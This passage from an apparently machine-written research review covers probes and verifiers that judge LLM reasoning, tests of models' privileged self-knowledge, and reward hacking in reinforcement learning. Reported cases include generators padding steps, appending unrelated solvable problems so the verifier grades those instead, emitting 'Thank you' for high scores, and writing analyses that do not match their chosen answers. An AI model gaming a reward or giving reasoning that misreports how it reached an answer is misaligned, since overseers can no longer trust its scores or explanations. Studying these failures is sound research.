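| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |

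On the first set, the probe performs much better than token certainty and clearly better than the word counts. Much of that advantage could come from problem difficulty, since prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required reach 0.686 alone. On the second set, adding hidden states to token certainty and six facts about the question raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for this gain just includes zero (−0.006 to 0.109). This baseline is demanding because one of the six facts was which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

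The last column compares a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, so difficulty cannot explain its results. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (confidence interval 64% to 83%), whereas Bulut's results were near 50% at similar points. One possible reason for the difference is that 48 tokens are a substantial part of a response limited to 448, but only the opening of a long mathematical solution.

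However, the text readers did about as well on the same pairs. The word-count reader matched the probe, and DeBERTa trailed it by two percentage points, well within the uncertainty. On this set, the probe found a real signal about the attempt, but that signal was also present in the text.

An advantage for the probe is more plausible on the first set, where its tie with DeBERTa depends on how responses were labelled. Ouro-RLTT sometimes continues writing after it has answered, and the original labels used its last answer. When Kirin used the first answer instead, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe rose to 0.777, although only 29 incorrect responses remained in the test. A broader comparison within questions also favoured the probe over DeBERTa by 0.096, but the 57 held-out pairs showed no clear difference.

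Kirin also found that the incorrect response reached its answer sooner in 78% of the 237 pairs from the second set. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. It may mainly detect that the model is about to answer too quickly, as in Bulut's two problems with very short failures. That would be a useful warning, but it is different from detecting a false step.

The result has not yet extended to other settings. The probe correctly ranked 53% of pairs from the same problem on GSM8K and 57% of the logic pairs on a closely related model. Both confidence intervals include 50%, the accuracy expected by chance.

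### Controls for a convincing study

To show that internal states contain something more than difficulty and visible text, a study needs to rule out several simpler explanations:

1. **The problem.** Compare attempts at the same problem. If there is only one attempt per problem, the probe should at least improve on a baseline that includes the question's features.
2. **The generator.** Keep the generator the same as well. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which examines coding agents, just knowing which model made an attempt gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.72. Predictors that read the run reached only 0.60 to 0.61.
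3. **The position.** A score may change over the course of a solution whatever its content. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore compares attempts at the same task only when they have reached the same step.
4. **An answer already given.** Check that the prefix does not state the answer. In an earlier version of the looped-model test, which read everything before the final-answer line, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then.
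5. **A capable reader of the text.** Fine-tune a pretrained language model on the same prefixes and labels. Simple baselines can also be too weak. Subhnil and colleagues found that a linear classifier did worse than a more flexible one on the same eleven text features, so using it would have exaggerated their probe's lead.
6. **The generator's output probabilities.** Fit these to the labels too, instead of using them raw. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, predicted whether irrelevant details in a physics question would lower a model's confidence in the right answer. Their probe reached 0.760, and a fitted measure of next-token uncertainty reached 0.727, too close to separate.
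7. **Shared problems and flawed labels.** Keep all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data, and use labels that do not depend on an answer's wording.

The comparison should also measure how much the probe adds to the best baseline on the same attempts, and researchers should decide beforehand the smallest gain they would count as meaningful. Subhnil and colleagues set such a margin. Their probe missed it, but adding its score to the text features improved the prediction.

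The within-problem comparison is the hardest of these to run, because it can use only problems that the generator sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Only 130 of the 1,164 questions in Kirin's second set yielded usable pairs, with four responses per question, and only 93 of 2,000 GSM8K problems did. Stronger generators will fail less often on such problems, so researchers will need harder problems and many more attempts per problem to detect a modest advantage.

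## Does a model know more about its own reasoning than another model reading it?

Text readers such as DeBERTa differ from the generator in size and training as well as in what they read. A closer comparison uses the same kind of probe and changes only the model whose hidden states it reads. Researchers give the same input to the generator, A, and to another model, B. They train one probe on A's hidden states and another on B's, both to predict whether A is right. If A's states contain information about A's correctness that B's states do not, the probe trained on A's states should do better. Researchers call such information privileged knowledge.

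*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same standard to models' reports about themselves. A model has privileged access to its own state only if it describes that state better than another model given the same prompt and text. The test concerns usable information, since anyone with the first model's weights could recompute its states from the text.

Studies of step verifiers seldom include this test. Li and Zhu, for example, repeated their HSRM experiments with three Llama generators but trained each verifier on its generator's own states. They did not run the same solutions through another model and train HSRM on that model's states.

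### Predicting success from the question alone

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the test with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, predicting in turn whether each model would answer correctly. Three of their question sets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) test recall of facts, and two (MATH and GSM1K) test mathematics. The probes used the model's state at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

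They describe a hidden state as a combination of two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private.

The public part represents features of the question that any model can detect, such as its topic. Only the private part, which is specific to one model, can provide privileged knowledge. It might reflect, for example, whether the model has retrieved a fact.

On the full test sets, a model's own states gave almost no advantage over another model's. Probes on other models did as well for all three generators in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. The exception was Gemma, but its states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' answers, so its advantage may come from better representations in general.

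Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding the information that only the model itself has about whether it will be right. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If a probe could predict perfectly from model B's states whether B will be right, its predictions would also be correct for model A on about 80% of factual questions, without any information specific to A.

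They therefore scored the probes again on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. A is right on them exactly when B is wrong, so a retrained probe could have succeeded by reversing B's signal.

On factual questions, the probe on the model's own states now beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and question set, but in mathematics it still had no advantage. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew after that. This pattern would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible outside reader, the advantage remained statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations.

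The advantage is small, and both probes do badly on these questions. On TriviaQA, the probe on Gemma's own states scored 0.034 higher in AUROC than the outside probe on average across layers, which closed 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe and a perfect score. Those two figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 for the probe on Gemma's own states and 0.50 for the outside probe. At the best layer, the corresponding figures imply about 0.56 and 0.48.

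Scoring only disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. The imaginary probe that predicts B's success perfectly would be wrong about A every time, giving it an AUROC of 0. Part of the lead may therefore arise because the outside probe picks up information about B's own success, which lowers its score on A. The result is still evidence of model-specific information, because this can only happen if B's states contain information specific to B. But the size of the lead does not show how much a monitor would gain from A's states, and on the full test sets the gain was close to zero. In mathematics, the outside probes did about as well despite the disadvantage, which makes the absence of a lead there more convincing.

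The difference between the two subjects makes sense. A model's ability to recall who wrote a song depends on what it learned in training, which another model can't tell from the question, but the difficulty of a mathematics problem is mostly visible in the problem itself.

These results have limited bearing on process supervision because the probes predict success from a prefix that contains no solution steps. A private signal could still appear once the model starts reasoning, and the experiment does not test whether a probe can recognise an invalid step.

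### Reading a written answer

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) let the judging model see the written answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether an answer to an MMLU question was right, and had each model judge its own answers and the other's. Across the models in the study, answers averaged 198 tokens, but those to mathematics questions often included more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The table shows AUROC.

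| Whose answers | Judged by Qwen2.5-72B | Judged by Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better judge of both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. If the models also had privileged knowledge, Qwen's lead should be larger on its own answers than on Llama's. Its lead was smaller on its own answers (0.054) than on Llama's (0.087).

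Without the written answers, Qwen led by 0.031 when predicting its own success and by 0.006 when predicting Llama's. We would expect a larger lead on its own success if Qwen had privileged knowledge of itself, and the result agrees with the factual results in *Masked by Consensus*. But the difference is small, and the paper reporting it gives no confidence intervals for it. When the judge can see the answer, its ability matters much more. Gemma3-4B judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma3-27B judged the same answers with 83.1%.

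These judges read finished answers. The nearest equivalent for unfinished reasoning is the looped-model experiment in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. DeBERTa read the same 48 tokens and did about as well as the probe on the second set of questions.

Privileged knowledge may be easier to find when the task is to predict a model's behaviour rather than its correctness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictor models used explanations to anticipate what another model would do. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a model of another family that had given the same answer. This held for every family tested, including Gemma 3, which does not reason at length before answering. Prefix value depends on what the generator will do next, so a model might have a similar advantage in estimating the value of its own prefixes, but this experiment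 did not test that.

### A reader that wrote nothing

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses only an outside reader, a separate model called the observer. It studies systems that retrieve documents and write a response based on them, where the common failure is a claim that the documents do not support. The observer reads the documents, the question and the response without generating any text. A probe averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response, reduces the average to 512 numbers and predicts whether the response contains an unsupported claim.

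The researchers trained the probes on 15,090 human-labelled responses and tested them on 2,700 more from six generators, including GPT-4. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. Part of that performance comes from differences between generators, whose rates of unsupported responses ranged from 9% to 56%. When AUROC was calculated separately for each generator, the best observer averaged 0.857. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02.

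The signal comes from reading the response. In a smaller test, a probe on the last token before the response had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while averaging over the response gave 0.73 to 0.80.

Asking the same observers directly whether the response was supported worked much worse, with AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the observers were given a single untuned instruction. Even so, a probe can do much better than a prompted judge without reading the generator's states. When an internal-state verifier beats a prompted judge, its advantage may therefore come from training the probe or from reading hidden states in general.

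Detecting many unsupported claims therefore doesn't require the generator's own states. This task suits an outside reader because the documents contain the evidence. When checking whether a step follows from earlier steps, an outside reader also has the evidence in the text, but Rathmayr and colleagues tested answers, summaries and descriptions of data, not chains of reasoning. They also did not train a probe on the generators' own states, so using those states might still have improved the results.

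### Errors that leave no trace

A probe can detect an error only if the error affects the states it reads. A generator's states may reflect uncertainty if it writes 6 × 8 = 46 in only some attempts, but they may look much as they do for a correct answer if it writes 46 every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors on factual questions. They count a wrong answer as self-consistent if the model gives it when always choosing the most probable token, and gives an answer with the same meaning in all 15 random samples. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

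The table gives the AUROC for telling each type of error from correct answers, averaged over four generators and two sets of questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Generator's token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probe on the generator's states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| That probe plus one on another model's states | 0.94 | 0.86 |

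Measuring agreement between samples can't detect self-consistent errors, because these are the errors on which all samples agree. The probe on the generator's states loses some accuracy on them but still does much better than chance, so most of them probably leave some trace in those states.

A second model helps because it often makes different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Some of the difference may be because the larger model knows more.

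Combining any two verifiers can help, as combining a probe with a PRM did, so the scores for each reader alone are more informative. Tan and colleagues reported these for self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions:

| Model whose states the probe reads | Alone | With the generator's own probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (the generator) | 0.825 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
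| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Probes on models less than half the generator's size came close to matching the generator's own probe. Probes on the two large models beat it, and adding the generator's probe to them raised AUROC by at most 0.005. On these errors, a more capable reader helped more than access to the generator. Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different family, but the evidence for size is much stronger than the evidence for a different family, which improved the combined score by only about 0.01.

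Reasoning models may miss similar errors. The main probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* missed most failures midway through reasoning, but the study did not test whether another model's hidden states would reveal them.

### Verification within and across model families

Models can also miss the same errors as other models in their family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested models as verifiers of their own answers, answers from other models in the same family and answers from models in other families. The study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then accepted or rejected the answer.

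They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Then 87% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 percentage points. If the verifier accepts half the wrong answers, the gain falls to 13 points.

Gains from verification were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when they verified answers from other model families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Training Qwen models to reason made them better at verifying other families' answers but reduced the gains from verifying their own.

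Shared blind spots are one explanation. Lu and colleagues suggest another, that strong reasoning models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The comparison also changes the solver, so a strong model that judges other families will often be judging weaker models, whose lower accuracy leaves more room for improvement.

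Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. This is consistent with the contrast in *Masked by Consensus*, although Lu and colleagues tested written verdicts rather than hidden states.

Using a different model as the verifier can raise or lower accuracy. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) examined close votes among several solutions to MATH problems. In 59 of these votes, a different model raised accuracy by 24.2 points, while another sample from the original model gave no gain. When the two models exchanged roles, the different verifier lowered accuracy by 11.2 points in 51 close votes.

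### Moving a probe to another model

A probe trained on one model normally fails on another because the two models' hidden states have different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each state through its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and calculate its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor:

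angle = arccos[(u·v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)],

where u is the vector for the new example and v the vector for the anchor. With 300 anchors, every example becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Suppose a partial solution is at 40° to one anchor and 75° to another in model A. If model B organises the same information similarly, it should produce similar angles, and a probe trained on A's angles should work on B's.

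The test used MATH solutions by four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Probes used hidden states averaged over the first 128 tokens, when nearly all solutions were still incomplete, to predict whether the final answer would be right.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on the same model's ordinary hidden states | 0.779 |
| Trained on the same model's angles | 0.818 |
| Trained on another model's angles, average | 0.752 |
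| Trained on another model's angles, best source chosen | 0.780 |

For the last row, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that worked best on the other source models, without using labels from the new model. The chosen probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model.

The transferred probe still reads the new model's own states, so the experiment does not show that another model can replace the generator as the reader. It suggests that the models represent their chances of success in similar ways. But the AUROCs compare solutions to different problems, so the transferred signal may be mostly problem difficulty.

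Transfer was weaker when both the model and the problems changed. A probe moved from MATH to GSM8K and to a new model had an AUROC of 0.705. That was better than the 0.630 of an ordinary probe moved to GSM8K within the same model, but below the 0.753 of an angle-based probe moved the same way.

The transferred MATH probes had AUROCs of only 0.524 to 0.531 on GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the original four. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so its states contained a signal that the transferred probes did not detect. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the MATH test that sends each token through selected parts of the network, called experts, but other differences in design or training could also explain the failure. Developers would need labelled solutions from the new model to discover such a failure, although the method is meant to make those labels unnecessary.

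## What happens when step scores are used to train the generator?

A verifier's mistake leads to one bad choice when the verifier only selects among finished solutions, but in reinforcement learning the same mistake trains the generator to write more of the text that the verifier overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Step scores give the generator more information than a single score for the answer, but they also give it more scoring errors to exploit.

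### How a score changes the generator

Most of the methods below use a policy gradient. The generator writes a solution, and the training program gives each step t an advantage A_t, an estimate of how much better the step was than usual. It then moves the generator's parameters in the direction

sum over steps of A_t × the gradient of log π(step t given its prefix),

where π is the generator's probability for that step. A positive advantage makes the step more likely after that prefix, and a negative one makes it less likely.

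Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to set the advantages from final answers alone. The generator writes a group of solutions to one problem. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every step in the solution gets that number. If all the solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

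With a score r for every step, the standard method credits a step with its own score and all the scores after it:

G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n.

The return G_t for a step includes the scores of later steps because an early step can make later ones succeed or fail. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average for other solutions to the same problem, turns G_t into an advantage.

### Summing the scores

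Suppose a PRM with scores between −1 and 1 grades three steps of an attempt at the baker's problem. The scores are invented.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 6 × 8 = 46 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 46 − 30 = 16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, the sum gives the restatement a credit of 0.5 and the false calculation a credit of −0.4, so training produces more restating and less calculating. Another restatement with the same score would raise the total from 0.5 to 1.4, and stopping after the first restatement would raise it to 0.9. If even sound steps get slightly negative scores, every extra step lowers the total, so training favors fewer steps instead.

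*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in real training. The generator learned to write introductory thinking without ever solving the problem. The paper's remedy, PURE, bases credit on the worst step score, which best-of-N also often uses to rank solutions. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score, and later steps get zero, as in the last column of the table. Adding a restatement no longer helps, because the minimum stays at −0.6.

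In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then sums as usual:

new score for step i = r_i × e^(−r_i/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps).

A small constant T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the false calculation in the table gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three generators on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed step scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum step score, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the best saved version of the same generator under each reward.

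| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| PRM scores only, minimum | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| PRM scores, plus right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

The paper gives 49.3% for PRM scores alone, but the five results it lists average 48.3%. The large lead in the last row comes almost entirely from AMC23, a 40-problem set where the model trained with the combined reward solved nine more problems than the models trained with either reward alone. The combined reward also led by 2 to 3 points with the other two generators. The clearer benefit is speed, since training with the PRM reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the training steps that answer-checking needed.

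Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, but a generator can still raise its reward by leaving out risky steps. In the example, the restatement alone has a minimum of 0.9. Something similar happened in every run that used only PRM scores. In the main run, after about 270 training steps, the generator began to write replies such as "Thank you" or nothing. The PRM scored these highly because its score for a step doesn't depend on whether more steps follow. Giving the generator known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this.

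In a run with doubled PRM scores, the generator started to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Neither the answer check nor the PRM penalised these solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Gaming a verifier that writes critiques

A verifier that reads the whole solution can detect when nothing follows a step, but a generator can exploit it in other ways. Rahman and colleagues tested this with the 14-billion-parameter verifiers they had trained on a judge's majority votes. The generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 17,000 problems.

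The simplest reward was the verifier's final yes or no on the whole solution. At first, the generator learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The verifier graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while benchmark accuracy fell close to zero. Format rules, such as allowing only one answer and no text after it, stopped this.

Adding step scores created new incentives. One reward was

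0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict, 1 or 0).

The generator raised its share of correct steps by splitting easy arithmetic into many steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, so each of ten correct steps earned 0.1, while a solution written as one step earned 1. The generator soon put whole solutions into a single step.

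Using the step verdicts more selectively worked better. This method rewarded only the steps judged correct in solutions that scored above their group's average, and penalized only the steps judged incorrect in solutions that scored below it. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. The method also needed a penalty on the number of steps, because the verifier missed more errors in long solutions.

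In the main result, the verifier had to examine each step before reaching a verdict, but the generator was trained only on that final verdict, given as one number per solution. The generator then averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training on known answers. When averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the scores were 45.2% and 41.4%, a similar lead. The result therefore supports checking the steps, but it doesn't show that the generator needs separate feedback on each one.

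All these verifiers stayed fixed while the generator changed. PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, keeps training the verifier too. It uses an implicit PRM, which needs only final-answer labels. In each round, the generator writes new solutions, a program checks their answers, and the PRM trains on the results. Its token scores are then combined with the answer reward. The PRM therefore keeps learning from the generator's latest solutions, including those the PRM overrates. A PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9% on Cheng and colleagues' five benchmarks. This is close to the 48.3% they reported when rewarding only right answers, but the training data differed.

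### Credit for an agent's steps

Agents may need step credit more than mathematics models do, because one run can contain dozens of actions and early attempts often all fail. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, get that credit from a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Their method, DM-PRM, gives a commercial decision model the log of a run and asks whether each action made progress. If p is the answer for one action, its credit is

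c = (p − average p in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of p in the group, or 0.1 if that is larger).

Training adds a multiple of c, the action's normalized score, to the ordinary GRPO advantage. If scores average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, c is +2 for an action rated 0.8 and −1.5 for one rated 0.1. Each action receives only its own credit, so a high score later in the run doesn't raise the credit of earlier actions.

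The agent was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, DM-PRM raised its success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms used for training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones, averaged over three training runs. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. When Fan and colleagues added DM-PRM to methods that already had a form of step credit, the gains were only 2 to 7 points, so much of the gain over GRPO may come from having any sensible step credit. In the first round of training, every attempt failed at 9 of the 16 household tasks and 14 of the 16 shopping tasks, so the agent learned nothing from GRPO about how to do them.

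Rewarding steps by a crude rule made the agent worse. Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a rule rewarding any valid action that had a new effect. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which earned the reward without advancing the task. Partway through training, it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each method was run only once.

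Good step scores can still mislead training if they are compared with the wrong baseline. Untrained shopping agents usually buy the wrong product, so purchases scored below the average across all steps and searches scored above it. Training on those scores taught the agent to search more and buy less. Comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches, solved the problem.

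DM-PRM provides little evidence about judging unfinished work, because its decision model sees the log of the complete run and its outcome. The scores depend on more than the outcome, since actions with no effect scored the same in successful and failed runs. But *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), which also takes step credit from a frozen decision model, reports that the credit is most useful when the model sees the rest of the run.

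### The case against step rewards

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and, in January 2025, listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. R1 instead learned mainly from automatic checks of its final answers. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step was correct. Model judges were not accurate enough, and human labelling would not scale. The researchers also expected generators to exploit any learned PRM, which would then need retraining, complicating the process. The hacking in later experiments supports the concern about exploitation, although PURE and ScalePRM show that developers can limit it.

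There is also a theoretical argument that outcome data may be nearly sufficient. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider data in which each solution comes only with the total of its step rewards. Totals can reveal the value of single steps. If steps A and B total 1 while A and C total 0, then B is worth 1 more than C. With enough data, a program can therefore search for the step rewards that best predict the totals. They prove that, with high probability, using these estimates to predict a new generator's average reward gives an error of at most about

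H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) ÷ N).

H is the number of steps, N is the number of solutions, M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage and is large if the new generator often takes steps that were rare in the data. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions to keep the same guarantee, whereas earlier analyses suggested that the number of solutions needed would grow exponentially with the number of steps.

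The proof assumes that the true step rewards are among the candidates and that the data cover what the new generator will write. Coverage is hard to achieve for text because each prefix includes every earlier step, so covering the last step means covering the entire solution. Standard guarantees for step feedback depend on the same kind of coverage, so this requirement doesn't put outcome data at a disadvantage, but the guarantee may be weak for both kinds of feedback.

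The theorem also concerns data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows an exponential gap in favour of step feedback when the learner gathers its own data during training. It also gives a simpler and more efficient algorithm for deterministic problems. Writing text counts as deterministic here because adding a given step to a prefix always produces the same new prefix.

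Jia and colleagues also prove that progress measured under any model can serve as an optimal step reward, while value can lead training to a worse result. Setlur and colleagues likewise prefer progress to value, but their experiments showed that the choice of model matters a great deal in practice.

The theorem does not address the safety argument for process supervision. If the total reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, no amount of data will make false steps like the baker's count against a solution.

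### What outcome rewards leave unsupervised

Two experiments from 2026 measured what happens to written reasoning when training rewards only the final answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks and took two measurements before and after training.

To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at each token and made the model answer immediately. The causal importance score is zero if the cuts never change the probability of the model's original answer. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The sufficiency score is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

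Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those tasks the model had nearly settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Where both measures ended below 0.15, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar accuracy. On the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by about 18 points. These results suggest that outcome rewards preserve useful reasoning mainly when the model needs it to find the answer.

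Yu and colleagues found two remedies for low causal importance and sufficiency. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, they first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also worked, with little or no loss of accuracy. Neither remedy scores individual steps. The measures also don't test whether the reasoning is valid, since a false step can be causally important.

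Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, checked individual claims. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to choose chess moves, first teaching them to write their analysis in a fixed format so that a program could extract each claim, such as a move's chance of winning, and compare it with a chess engine's output. They rewarded one version of each model only for its move, and the other for both its move and the accuracy of its claims. The reward for accurate claims gave more weight to the kinds of claim that the model still got wrong most often.

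| Model and training | Best move found | Error in claimed win rates | Move matches own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move rewarded | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move and claims rewarded | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move rewarded | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
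| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis worse. After this training, in more than two-thirds of positions, the Llama model chose a move that its own analysis did not rate highest. Rewarding the claims fixed the analysis without reducing accuracy.

A test on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave a milder version of the same result. Outcome training raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%. The share of correct calculations rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers that matched the preceding reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Rewarding correct claims raised the share of correct calculations to 90.5% and the share of matching answers to 88.9%, with accuracy at 76.3%.

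The improvement is partly expected, because Kim and colleagues measured the same properties they rewarded. It is still valuable if readers need those properties. Program checks also avoid the errors of a learned PRM, although they only work where a program can verify the claims. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applies a similar idea to structured reasoning tasks. The evidence is mixed on whether training needs step rewards to produce right answers, but outcome rewards alone are clearly not enough to keep the written reasoning accurate and connected to the answer.

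### Rewarding internal states

Checking written claims leaves the generator's internal states unsupervised. A simple way to supervise them is to reward the generator's confidence in its own next tokens, called self-certainty. In a test by Rahman and colleagues, this reward kept rising throughout training, but accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps because the generator had learned to be confident in wrong answers. Rewarding agreement among 16 solutions failed at about the same point, when the generator began to repeat the same wrong answers.

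The Attention Process Reward Model, or APRM, learns from final-answer labels instead of trusting the generator's confidence. It is the verifier that Han and colleagues built in response to textual reward aliasing. APRM has about 46 million parameters and works as follows:

1. It takes the last layer's hidden state for every token and an average of the attention weights in the last few layers.
2. It combines each token's hidden state with those of the tokens that it attends to.
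3. It pools the tokens into 64 weighted averages, called concepts, and uses the attention weights to calculate how strongly the concepts are connected.
4. A graph network, which passes information along the strongest connections, combines the concepts into one score.

Training uses two losses. The ranking loss for a right solution with score s⁺ and a wrong solution to the same problem with score s⁻ is

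max(0, 0.2 − (s⁺ − s⁻)).

This loss is zero when the right solution scores at least 0.2 higher. With scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1. The counterfactual loss has the same form, but compares a right solution with a copy whose attention weights the researchers have scrambled. This encourages APRM to use the attention weights. The counterfactual loss has a much smaller weight, 0.05.

In one test with the 1.7-billion-parameter generator, APRM made little use of attention when trained without the counterfactual loss. It ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly, and shuffling the attention weights lowered this only to 76.2%. With the loss, it ranked 78.6% correctly, and shuffling lowered this to 62.5%. The loss therefore made APRM depend heavily on attention but raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Attention helped more with another generator, where APRM ranked 91.9% of mathematics pairs correctly,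 compared with 84.4% for a network of similar size that used only hidden states.

Despite its name, APRM gives one score to the whole solution, so it is an outcome reward model in the sense used here and cannot identify a faulty step. During reinforcement learning, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score, multiplies the difference by a constant, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage of every token in that solution. It does this only when the group contains both right and wrong answers, so APRM adds nothing when every attempt fails.

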